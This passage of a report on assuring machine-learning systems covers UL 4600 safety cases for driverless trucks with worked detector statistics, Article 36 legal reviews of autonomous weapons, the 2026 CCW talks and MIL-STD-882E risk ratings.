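Developers may exclude difficult conditions from the operational design domain, but they then have to argue that the exclusion is itself safe. UL gives the example of a vehicle that is not designed for snow. Snow can still fall unexpectedly during a trip, so the developer argues that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow. The developer also argues, with evidence, that such stops will be rare enough where the vehicle is deployed for the extra risk to be acceptable. This second argument depends on local weather, so it would fail in northern Norway, where snow is common, even though the same vehicle would be equally able to stop.

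Retraining means revisiting much of the safety argument. According to Wagner and Carlan, UL 4600 emphasises analysing how each change to the system affects the safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the Adelard report for Dstl, advises retraining whenever new kinds of object appear in the environment, so some retraining is unavoidable. The tests have to change too, because if developers reuse the same test set after every round of training, they may end up with a network that has in effect memorised the answers.

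### An argument for one detector

Suppose a driverless truck on rural public roads has the same risk limit and encounter rate as the vehicle in the ISO/PAS 8800 example: one collision with a person in 10 million km, and one encounter every 1,000 km. A short argument for its pedestrian detector, again with invented numbers, might run as follows:

- Top claim: the truck is acceptably safe to drive on these roads with nobody aboard.
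- Claim about people on foot: it hits at most one in 10 million km.
- Argument: it will stay within this limit if the detector and a backup sensor together miss at most one person in 10,000.
- Claim about the detector: it misses at most one person in 100.
- Claim about the backup: it catches at least 99 of every 100 people whom the detector misses.
- Evidence for the detector: in 3,000 recorded encounters that the developers had kept out of training, it missed 12 people.

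Twelve misses in 3,000 is a rate of 0.4%. If the recordings are representative, the developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.65%, which is well within the 1% limit.

The claim about the backup is harder to support because it concerns only the people whom the detector misses. To reach 95% confidence, the developers would need about 300 such misses, with the backup catching every one, which would take about 75,000 encounters at the measured rate. Testing the backup on everybody and multiplying the two miss rates would require fewer encounters, but it assumes that the failures are independent. Koopman, Kane and Black list this assumption among the mistakes they have seen in real safety arguments. If glare affects both sensors, the backup might catch 99% of all people but only 80% of those the detector misses. The detector would then be allowed to miss at most one person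 in 2,000, but it misses one in 250.

### A defeater and its answer

Even the evidence for the detector is open to doubt. Suppose a reviewer notices that most of the recordings come from the company's industrial sites, where nearly everyone wears a high-visibility vest. The detector may have learned to find vests rather than people. This doubt is an undercutting defeater. Koopman, Kane and Black describe a similar case, in which a network uses shirt colour to predict whether someone will step into the road, and the testers never think to vary the colour.

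The developers first split the results:

| | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a vest | 2,700 | 3 | 0.1% |
| No vest | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| All | 3,000 | 12 | 0.4% |

The doubt was justified, because on a public road where one person in ten wears a vest, the detector would miss about 2.7% of people, nearly three times the limit. This evidence counts directly against the claim, so the defeater is now a rebutting one.

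Restricting the operational design domain to people in vests would not work, since anyone with a flat tyre may end up walking along the road. The developers instead collect training images of people in ordinary clothes and retrain the detector. They then record 1,000 new encounters with people not wearing vests. The detector misses three of them, which gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.8%. The developers also repeat the tests with vests, in case retraining has made those results worse. Finally, they film the same people crossing with and without a vest to check that the vest no longer makes much difference.

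The safety case should keep both the defeater and its answer. An army that reads them will see that the developers tested vests and ordinary clothes but not camouflage, so the answer does not resolve the doubt for a truck driving among soldiers.

### Safety performance indicators

Nobody can be sure of finding every defeater before release, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case has become false. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, require an indicator to have a measured quantity, a threshold, and a claim that fails if the measurement crosses the threshold. A camera's miss rate is not an indicator by itself, because the acceptable rate depends on what the other sensors catch.

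Suppose 200 of the trucks together drive 2 million km and encounter about 2,000 people a month. If the detector misses one person in 100, the limit in its claim, the fleet will record about 20 misses a month. An alarm set at 21 misses would often go off by chance. If it were set at 30, a detector exactly at the limit would trigger it in about 2% of months, and one that missed two people in 100 would trigger it in about 95%.

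The fleet records between four and nine misses a month for five months. In the sixth month it records 34, 25 of them on a new route past orchards, where pickers carry ladders on their shoulders. The claim about the detector no longer holds on that route. The company could suspend the route while it adds images of people carrying ladders to the training data and tests the new network. Edge Case Research (2020) lists training data, testing and operating procedures among the possible root causes that developers should diagnose and fix after an alert. Wagner and Carlan would consider grounding the whole fleet for a serious violation.

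Detector misses are a leading indicator that can give warning before anybody is hurt, while collisions are a lagging indicator and much slower. At the limit of one collision per 10 million km, this fleet would hit someone about every five months. Even if the truck were exactly as safe as claimed, there would be an 18% chance of a collision in the first month, so a collision that early would not by itself disprove the claim. Koopman and Kane make the same point with a budget of one incident per 100 million km, which this fleet would take more than four years to drive.

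However, the leading indicator counts a miss only when something else, usually the backup sensor, has detected the person. If low sun blinds both sensors, the count stays low until the truck hits someone. Having people check a random sample of recordings would help.

Small fleets collect data even more slowly. Twenty military trucks that each drive 1,000 km a month would have 20 encounters a month at the civilian rate, so they would need more than eight years to match one month of the civilian fleet's data. An army would have to rely more on tests before deployment, or pool its data with other users of the same software.

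### Published frameworks and binding rules

Several developers have published outlines of their safety cases. Uber's self-driving unit did so in 2019, before UL 4600 appeared. Aurora, a self-driving truck company that later bought the unit, followed in 2021, and Waymo described its approach in 2023. These outlines show which claims a company intends to support, but generally not the test results behind them.

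Wagner and Carlan have published the first nine levels of a safety argument for any automated vehicle. Its top claim is that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough for its operational design domain. The three supporting claims are that the organisation can be trusted, that its engineers designed and tested the system rigorously, and that it deals properly with hazards found in operation. The framework takes its hazard analysis from MIL-STD-882E, so this civilian safety case already uses a military method.

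UL 4600 remains voluntary, but binding rules are beginning to require safety cases. In June 2026, the United Nations adopted a regulation for countries where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, and a global technical regulation suited to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both call for a safety case and for a system at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In a meeting record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the two regulations rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

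UN Regulation No. 185, the regulation for approval countries, was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. The regulation becomes law six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) gave a start date about a month after the June vote, which does not fit the formal notice. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, under which the European Commission requires manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

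The global technical regulation binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law. In the United States, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on the draft in January. A document on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) shows that by October the agency was considering a chapter on safety cases for its voluntary guidance. American developers may therefore go some time without a legal duty to produce a safety case.

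None of these rules requires an army to ask for a safety case. But a company that sells the same system in Europe will soon have to produce one for the authorities to review, and a military buyer can ask to see it.

### Persuasive cases and weak evidence

The main criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Britain's Nimrod aircraft illustrate the danger, since they had a safety case before one of them exploded in 2006.

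The truck's detector shows how this can happen. Before the reviewer asked about vests, the case had a clear claim, 3,000 test encounters and a respectable confidence level, and nothing in its structure revealed the problem. Learned components make such mistakes easier, because a vehicle can pass a test for the wrong reason. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of a vehicle that avoids a pedestrian only because its partly random route planner happened to choose a clear path.

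More testing cannot remove the need for judgement. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) estimates that ten million test miles without a serious incident would still be a hundred times too few to show that a vehicle is as safe as a typical human driver. The paper proposes relying on engineering rigour, feedback from the field and a transparent safety culture as well as testing. These are reasonable grounds for trust, but they are easier to describe persuasively than a collision rate.

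Defenders of safety cases have adopted much of Leveson's advice. Searching for defeaters means trying to show that the argument is wrong, and the prompts in UL 4600 make it harder to leave out a pitfall that other developers have already encountered. Safety performance indicators add a test whose result doesn't depend on how well the safety case is written. If the fleet records 34 misses against a threshold of 30, the claim has failed. Wagner and Carlan also reject the argument that developers can start with low standards because later updates will fix the bugs.

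These replies work best against errors that someone has already thought of. A prompt about biased data would have helped catch the vests only if an engineer had looked at the pictures with that question in mind, and a developer under pressure to launch has little reason to look carefully. Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also asked how anyone would measure equivalence to a competent and careful human driver.

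UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company as the developer. *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (Koopman, 2022) and related posts explain that, since the second edition, the assessor has had to examine the technical substance of the case as well as its form. But the developer does not have to show the case to anyone outside the company, and the assessment report states how far the case conforms to the standard without reproducing its contents. A military buyer that receives only the report cannot find out details such as what the people in the test images were wearing. The buyer therefore needs a contract that gives it access to the case and its evidence.

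## Legal review of new weapons under Article 36

Engineers use ISO 26262, SOTIF and UL 4600 to prevent injury. A weapon injures people when it works as intended, so a state that buys one needs another basis for deciding whether it is acceptable. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, provides that basis. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to assess a new weapon under that law before they use it.

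### Who has to review what

Article 36 obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other international rule that applies to that state. The duty therefore begins while a weapon is still being studied, and it covers states that import weapons as well as those that make them. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" also lets a reviewer find a weapon lawful against ships on the open sea but unlawful in a crowded harbour, and approve it with that restriction. The Protocol prescribes no review procedure, and states keep most of their results secret.

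Article 36 binds only states, so a company that sells driving software to an army has no obligation under it, although the company may hold much of the information that the army's lawyers need. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia, China and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not. It is hard to argue that customary international law, which is unwritten, requires states outside the Protocol to review new weapons, because so few states openly do so. Customary law does forbid every state to use indiscriminate weapons, and a state that skips the review may not discover that a weapon is indiscriminate until it has killed civilians.

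The United States reviews its weapons even though it has not ratified Additional Protocol I, which contains Article 36. The Pentagon first ordered legal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol was adopted, and its current policy covers modified weapons as well as new ones. Lawyers in each military department review the weapons their own service buys. They check whether a treaty binding on the United States prohibits that class of weapon, whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, and whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adds further approvals for autonomous weapons.

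### Rules about the weapon itself

States that have joined the Protocol add a question about the environment, which makes four:

| What the reviewer has to settle | Example of a weapon that fails |
|---|---|
| Does a treaty that binds this state ban this kind of weapon? | A laser designed to blind people |
| Would it cause injury or suffering beyond what its military purpose needs? | A bullet designed to explode inside the body |
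| Is it indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects? | A rocket so inaccurate that it can hit nothing smaller than a city |
| Would its makers intend or expect it to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment? | A defoliant for stripping whole forests |

Reviewers judge the weapon in its normal or expected use. A rifle passes, even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it.

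Two allies can reach different legal conclusions about the same weapon because they have different obligations. A state that has joined the treaty against cluster munitions must reject a cluster bomb that the United States, which has not joined, may approve. The United States also does not regard the Protocol's environmental rule as binding on it. An army that imports a weapon therefore cannot simply adopt the seller's legal review, even if it trusts the seller's lawyers.

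For most weapons, design documents and a modest set of tests are enough to settle all four points. Lawyers need to know what the warhead does to a body and how far from the aiming point it lands, and neither depends much on who or what is in the area.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law also has rules for attacks with any weapon. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A related rule protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

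The proportionality rule prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Compliance depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on how many people the attack killed.

Precautions in attack are the steps that people planning or deciding on an attack must take to spare civilians. These people must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

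An officer who wants to destroy an ammunition truck parked beside a market has to apply all of these rules. Distinction permits an attack on the truck but not on the stalls. If the officer expects the explosion to kill twenty shoppers, proportionality may rule out the attack. If the truck will still be there at midnight, when the market is empty, precautions require the officer to wait, where feasible.

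Reviewers traditionally left the rules on attacks out of weapons reviews because a soldier would apply them when using the weapon. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, so it takes over part of what the soldier used to do. Many lawyers now argue that a review of such a weapon has to establish whether people can use it and still comply with those rules.

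### Why learned components strain the review

An old-fashioned anti-tank mine explodes under more than a certain weight, so a reviewer can work out which vehicles it endangers. A learned component has no such rule for the reviewer to read, and whether a weapon that relies on such a component can tell a tank from a tractor depends on the light, the terrain, the angle and the kinds of tractor in its training data. The weapon's legality therefore depends on how it performs in particular circumstances. To assess it, lawyers need test results broken down by situation and an estimate of how often each situation will occur in use, which they have seldom had to request before.

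The Australian researchers Tim McFarland and Zena Assaad also note that reviewers ordinarily assume they can get all the relevant facts about a weapon. For a weapon that chooses targets, these facts would include the reasons for its choices, but even the developers of some of the most capable systems cannot explain in detail how the software reached a decision.

How well the software must perform is also unsettled. An international tribunal judged soldiers in the former Yugoslavia by whether they reasonably believed that their target was military, and at least two states require "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement. Both standards describe a person's state of mind. Some commentators would instead require the software to perform at least as well as a trained operator, though lawyers dispute whether any error rate can show that a weapon is lawful. The reviewing state has to choose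 its own standard, much as a developer following UL 4600 has to choose its own risk target.

### A munition that looks for tanks

A hypothetical munition circles an area for up to two hours and dives on the first object its learned recogniser classifies as a tank. It carries an ordinary anti-tank warhead, so no treaty bans it, and it causes no unusual suffering or environmental damage. The remaining doubt is whether an operator can direct it at a specific military target, which depends on the recogniser.

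The army tests the recogniser on 2,000 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles. It correctly classifies 1,900 of the tanks (95%) and mistakes 20 of the civilian vehicles (1%) for tanks. The share of attacks that would hit civilian vehicles depends on both these invented rates and what is in the search area. The table assumes that the munition inspects vehicles in random order.

| Search area | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Attacks that hit a civilian vehicle |
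|---|---|---|---|
| Desert front line | 90 | 10 | About 0.1% |
| Farmland | 5 | 500 | About 51% |
| Farmland at harvest | 5 | 500 | About 67% |

The recogniser wrongly accepts 1% of civilian vehicles in both the desert and the farmland. In the desert, it would accept about 85 of the 90 tanks and, on average, 0.1 civilian vehicles. On the farmland, it would accept nearly all five tanks but also five of the 500 civilian vehicles, so an attack there is about as likely to hit a civilian vehicle as a tank.

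Harvest raises the expected number of errors because the recogniser mistakes farm machines for tanks far more often than it does cars and vans. Farm machines made up only 100 of the 2,000 civilian vehicles in the tests but accounted for 18 of the 20 errors. The error rate is therefore 18% for farm machines but only about 0.1% for cars and vans. Ordinarily, 25 of the 500 vehicles on the farmland are farm machines. When harvest doubles the number of farm machines to 50, the expected errors rise from about five to more than nine.

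A reviewer who sees these results would probably not call the munition indiscriminate by nature, since soldiers can direct it at tanks in the desert. But the reviewer could hardly approve it for the farmland. The sensible result is a conditional approval, limited to areas where recent reconnaissance has found few civilian vehicles. According to a United Nations transcript, Mexico argued at UN talks in September 2026 that legal reviews are necessary to identify such conditions in advance. The conditions resemble a driverless truck's operational design domain, but they are harder to keep to. The truck's developers can look up how often it snows on a route, but a column of refugees can enter the munition's search area an hour after the reconnaissance flight.

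Even a perfect tank recogniser would leave other legal problems unsolved. Some armies use armoured ambulances built on the same chassis as their troop carriers, and the law gives ambulances special protection. A tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender looks much the same from above as one about to fire. If a tank is parked against the wall of a clinic, correct recognition makes an attack more likely but does not establish whether the harm to patients would be excessive. The commander must judge this before launch, for every place in the area where the munition might find a tank over the next two hours. A reviewer might therefore also cut the search time, or require a radio link that lets an operator call off the attack. The link would need its own tests, since an enemy may jam it.

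The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These limits would narrow the problem. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may have returned to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. A tank seldom changes status in this way. The restriction would not have saved the farmer, because the recogniser misclassified the tractor as an object that is military by nature.

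### Reviewing by function, from the start and after every change

Damian Copeland, an Australian lawyer who specialises in weapons reviews, proposes a functional approach. The reviewer lists what the weapon's software does and picks out the functions that international humanitarian law regulates, chiefly those a soldier would otherwise perform. For each of these, the state decides how much human input remains, how well the software must comply with the relevant rule and how to ensure it keeps complying. In the munition, flying to the search area needs little legal attention, but the rule of distinction applies to recognising tanks and the rule of precautions applies to aborting a dive.

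This approach is useful for dual-use software because a component's origin doesn't matter. ROGUE-Fires, the Marine Corps missile carrier, would probably need little legal review of its driving software if that software only moves the vehicle and people choose the targets. If the launcher took its own position from the driving system, however, an error in the localiser could affect where a missile goes, and the reviewer would have to examine the localiser. The approach can also bring a purely civilian component into a review. If a munition's makers added a pedestrian detector from a car so that the munition aborts when people are nearby, the detector would perform part of a legal duty, and its miss rate would become evidence in the review. Its civilian test results would be of little use because the munition would receive only aerial images, which the University of York's guidance gave as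 an example of what to exclude from a car's training data.

Software functions do not always separate neatly, which weakens the functional approach. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki advised against end-to-end driving networks because they have no separate parts to assess, and a munition that used a single network to steer its fins from camera images would have the same problem. The reviewer could still test the complete weapon, but if it failed to distinguish a tractor from a tank, the reviewer could not identify which part was at fault.

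Another common proposal is to involve lawyers from the earliest stages of design, which fits Article 36 well, since the duty begins with "study". A lawyer who saw the munition's test plan early could ask for more farm machines and some armoured ambulances while they were still easy to add. Engineers would also learn that they needed the radio link in time to build it in. But a lawyer who has spent three years helping to design a weapon may find it hard to reject. Nancy Leveson raised much the same worry about people who write safety cases. A second lawyer could make the final decision instead. An army that buys a finished commercial component cannot involve its lawyers in the component's early design, and they depend on whatever records the developer kept.

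States also need to review a weapon again after it changes. States known to conduct reviews generally treat a modified weapon as "new" if the modification could matter legally, and the Red Cross agrees. With learned components, such modifications may be frequent. If the munition's developers retrain the recogniser with thousands of pictures of farm machines, the error rate for those machines might fall from 18% to 2% while the error rate for armoured ambulances rises from 3% to 12%. The army would miss that rise if it repeated only the tests on farm machines.

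A full legal review of every software update would be slow, and pointless for changes such as a correction to a fuel gauge. A state could instead have engineers rerun the whole set of tests after each retraining and require a new legal review whenever the errors for any protected category rise by more than an agreed amount. This would not detect a rise in errors for categories left out of the tests.

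### Weapons that keep learning

Developers usually finish training a neural network before anyone uses it, and the network stays fixed until they release an update. Some future weapons, however, may continue to learn during operations. Many specialists have suggested that states review such weapons after deploying them, and McFarland and Assaad examine whether a state could lawfully do so.

McFarland and Assaad first consider a single review before deployment for weapons that continue learning in operation. The reviewers would have to anticipate everything the weapon might encounter, how each encounter might change its behaviour, and whether every resulting behaviour would be lawful. McFarland and Assaad think this may be technically impossible except for weapons whose learning is very tightly limited. This difficulty makes it appealing to approve the initial version for a limited set of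 scenarios, monitor it in operation and review what it has learned at intervals.

Article 36 is preventive, but if lawyers review a new behaviour only after the weapon has acquired it, the weapon may already have used that behaviour in an attack. McFarland and Assaad therefore accept periodic reviews only if each one covers both the weapon's present behaviour and the behaviours it could reasonably be expected to acquire before the next review. The developers have to limit the learning, or the state has to shorten the intervals between reviews, until the reviewers can be sufficiently certain that they have covered those behaviours. The greater the legal risk from what the weapon might learn, the tighter those limits have to be.

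An armed drone that returns to base after each flight illustrates the condition. The drone treats an object as a tank only if its recogniser's confidence score is above a threshold. Suppose the recogniser is fixed, and the drone can learn only to move the threshold between 0.90 and 0.99. Lowering the threshold can only add to the objects it accepts, so it will mistake civilian vehicles for tanks most often at 0.90. If the reviewers find the drone acceptable at that setting, they have covered the false alarms at every threshold it could learn. If the drone can instead retrain the whole recogniser in flight, the reviewers have no known worst case to test, and the condition is much harder to meet.

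McFarland and Assaad distinguish learning that needs a new legal review from learning that does not. A weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target is pursuing the same goal more efficiently. They would call this optimisation and require no further review, as long as it does not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. If the weapon learns to fire at targets closer to civilians than the original review assumed, the risk has changed, and people have to reconsider whether the state is taking all feasible precautions. This should hold even if the new behaviour destroys more tanks.

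The distinction is sound, but before deciding that no review is necessary, somebody has to establish that an apparent improvement has not raised the risk to civilians. That requires most of the same tests as a review. Forecasting what a weapon may learn in a month is also the same kind of problem as forecasting what it may learn in its lifetime. A shorter interval makes the problem smaller, but a few unusual encounters could still produce a large change.

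Some of the obstacles are practical. Reviewers may not be able to reach a weapon during combat, and few people have the necessary expertise. If 300 drones each learn from their own flights, the army eventually has 300 different weapons to review. It could have each drone report its changes automatically and alert the lawyers when one looks significant, or it could turn off learning in the field and retrain all the drones together at base. Retraining at base makes the drones somewhat less adaptable, but it leaves only one version to test.

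### How many states conduct reviews

Nobody keeps an official register of the states that review new weapons, so any count depends on what governments disclose. The usual estimate, now several years old, is that fewer than 20 of the more than 170 parties to the Protocol do so. Some states may conduct reviews without saying so, and others may have a written procedure that they rarely use.

Review procedures differ considerably, even among the states that are open about them. Sweden has a standing committee of lawyers and medical and technical experts. In the United Kingdom, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre conduct the reviews, while the United States divides them among its military departments. A committee that includes an engineer is presumably more likely to notice that 18 of 20 errors involve farm machines. Any lawyer could commission the same analysis, but would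 first have to realise that it was needed.

States have begun to compare their methods. Australia and Israel have described their procedures at UN meetings. In March 2025, government experts presented national practice on autonomous weapons at the third in a series of meetings on legal reviews. Argentina has suggested that sharing information could lead to standard procedures and narrow the gap between countries that produce weapons and those that only buy them. Importers stand to gain most, because they have the same duty to review weapons as producers but far less access to the design.

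### The November 2026 conference and the draft text

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The legal news service Jurist reported that their review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The parties instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

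Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night of the conference, the draft text contained a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the prohibitions, and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold regards the outcome as a failure. The Swiss president of the conference called it a significant step forward, since the need for consensus had put an immediate treaty mandate out of reach.

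On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the experts adopted by consensus a report containing a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, provides that states "should" conduct legal reviews and should also review any modification that significantly affects a weapon's anticipated effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. Under that provision, the recogniser retrained on farm machines would clearly need another review. The draft also calls for states to test autonomous weapons, including through realistic simulations of their use, and to reduce unintended bias in data sets.

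Critics objected that the word "should" turned an existing duty into advice. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that participants in a January consultation raised this objection about both reviews and testing. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded the experts that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation.

By the day the experts adopted the report, its paragraph on legal reviews had been changed to say "must". According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said a few hours before the adoption that "must" only reflects existing obligations and that each state conducts reviews in accordance with its own obligations. On that reading, the paragraph gives a state outside the Protocol no new duty to conduct reviews.

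The July 2026 draft set stricter testing requirements than the December one. According to the ICRC's summary, states would have to test autonomous weapons in realistic and variable operational environments and ensure that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were adequately predictable and reliable. A test programme for the munition would fit this description if it included harvest time, but not if it were confined to the desert. The word "adequately", however, does not specify how predictable or reliable the functions must be.

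The July wording shows the direction of the talks better than their result, because a few delegations obtained substantial changes in the final week. Austria later complained that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the adopted report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

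The December draft also called for states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would stop a drone from extending its own search area, but it is less clear that it would stop the drone from retraining its recogniser. Retraining can change what the drone attacks even if the search area, the duration and the instruction to look for tanks stay the same.

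For dual-use software, the definition of an autonomous weapon matters as much as the duty to review one. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair of the expert group said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. A civilian origin would therefore not exempt a system from the definition. However, driving software alone cannot engage a target, and a self-driving missile carrier would probably fall outside the definition if people select the targets and fire the missiles. Türkiye also stated its understanding that the provisions on human control do not preclude autonomous navigation within limits that a person has authorised.

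Türkiye also stated that the report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A country that imports the tank-hunting munition could therefore have a duty to review it, but no right under the report to find out how many examples of tractors its training data contained.

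## Military system safety and operational testing

A munition can pass its legal review and still explode while a soldier is loading it. Armed forces manage such dangers through system safety, the engineering discipline of finding hazards, reducing them and having a named authority accept the remaining risk. Before fielding a system, they also conduct operational test and evaluation, in which representative users operate it in realistic conditions, including against a simulated opponent. Together, system safety and operational testing are the closest military counterpart to an automotive safety case. Engineers and testers do most of this work, which runs alongside the legal review.

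### The risk matrix in MIL-STD-882E

US military programmes follow MIL-STD-882E, a 2012 standard whose current version is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). Gill presented its eight-step process to a defence-industry conference in *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). A team documents its approach, identifies hazards, assesses the risk of each and chooses measures to reduce it. The team then carries them out, verifies that they work, asks the right authority to accept the remaining risk and manages that risk for the rest of the system's life.

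Engineers assess a hazard by rating how severe the resulting accident could be and how likely it is. Under the military standard, an accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. ISO 26262 bases severity only on injury, so a fire that destroys a driverless truck on an empty road has a severity of zero under ISO 26262, while the military standard counts the loss of the truck.

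| Probability (example thresholds) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

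The 2012 edition of *MIL-STD-882E* added a sixth level, "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist.

Suppose an army buys the driverless truck from the UL 4600 example, which hits at most one person in 10 million km, and drives it 200,000 km over its working life. At that maximum rate, it has about a 2% chance of hitting somebody. Because a collision could be fatal, that probability makes the risk High. For a Medium rating, the army would have to show a rate below one collision in 200 billion km, which no test programme could do. If the engineers instead assess a single 100 km trip, the probability is one in 100,000 and the same truck is rated Serious. Programmes choose the interval themselves, so a rating means little unless the engineers state the interval with it.

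The matrix has no separate rating for controllability, so the driver's effect is included in the probability of an accident. Removing an alert driver raises that probability. This avoids a controllability rating that is almost always C3, but it also makes it harder to see how much the estimate depends on the reactions of people nearby.

Like ISO 26262, the matrix doesn't count a failed mission. That kind of failure has to come out in operational testing.

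### Rating software by how much it controls

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate how much control software has over a hazard instead of assigning a probability to its failure. LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, quotes the standard's reason, which is that nobody can estimate software reliability the way they estimate hardware reliability. The National Defense Industrial Association's slides, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), place this assessment in the mandatory part of the process. This rating and the severity of the hazard together give a criticality index from 1 (the most demanding) to 5.

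| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can step in before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software only informs a person's decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
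| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than in "autonomous weapon". A simple engine controller can fall into category 1 if nothing could correct its errors in time, while a complex program that suggests routes to a dispatcher may belong in category 4.

If a truck's pedestrian detector is the only thing that can trigger emergency braking, it belongs in category 1. Its index is also 1, because a pedestrian it misses could die. Adding an independent monitor moves the detector to category 2 but leaves the index at 1. The index drops to 2 only when the truck has several independent safeguards for every hazardous condition.

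At index 1, the team has to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and then run in-depth safety tests. A neural network poses the same problem here as under ISO 26262. However, if the team leaves these tasks incomplete, MIL-STD-882E has it record the software's contribution to risk as High and ask for a decision. A programme can therefore field a learned component that the standard's methods cannot fully assess, as long as a senior official knowingly accepts the risk.

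MIL-STD-882E gives little detail on which safeguards suit which level of risk. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the automotive standard to fill that gap. Methods have also moved from military to civilian use, since the civilian framework by Wagner and Carlan takes its hazard analysis from MIL-STD-882E. Applying ISO 26262 to military systems is sensible for conventional electronics, but it helps less with neural networks because many of the standard's methods do not apply to them.

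### Who accepts the remaining risk

Nobody may expose people or equipment to a known hazard until the appropriate authority has accepted the risk. MIL-STD-882E leaves the choice of that authority to separate Pentagon instructions. Traditionally, a service's top acquisition official accepts High risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes accepts Serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the future users must also formally agree.

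When a military official signs to accept a risk, the signature records who knew about the risk and decided to take it. However, that official is usually also responsible for the programme's cost and schedule, and relies on the engineers to rate the risk. UL 4600 has no equivalent to this signature, because it lets the developer choose both the risk target and the person who approves the release.

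The 2023 amendment added civilian harm to the standard to carry out a Pentagon action plan, which *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023) describes. Larger changes may follow. According to a 2024 briefing to the NDIA, a Pentagon working group will consider non-government standards on system safety before it updates the requirements. The group could recommend revising the military standard, cancelling it in favour of a non-government one, or replacing parts of it with references to such standards. If the group chose a civilian standard, a company with one product for both markets would have less of its safety case to adapt.

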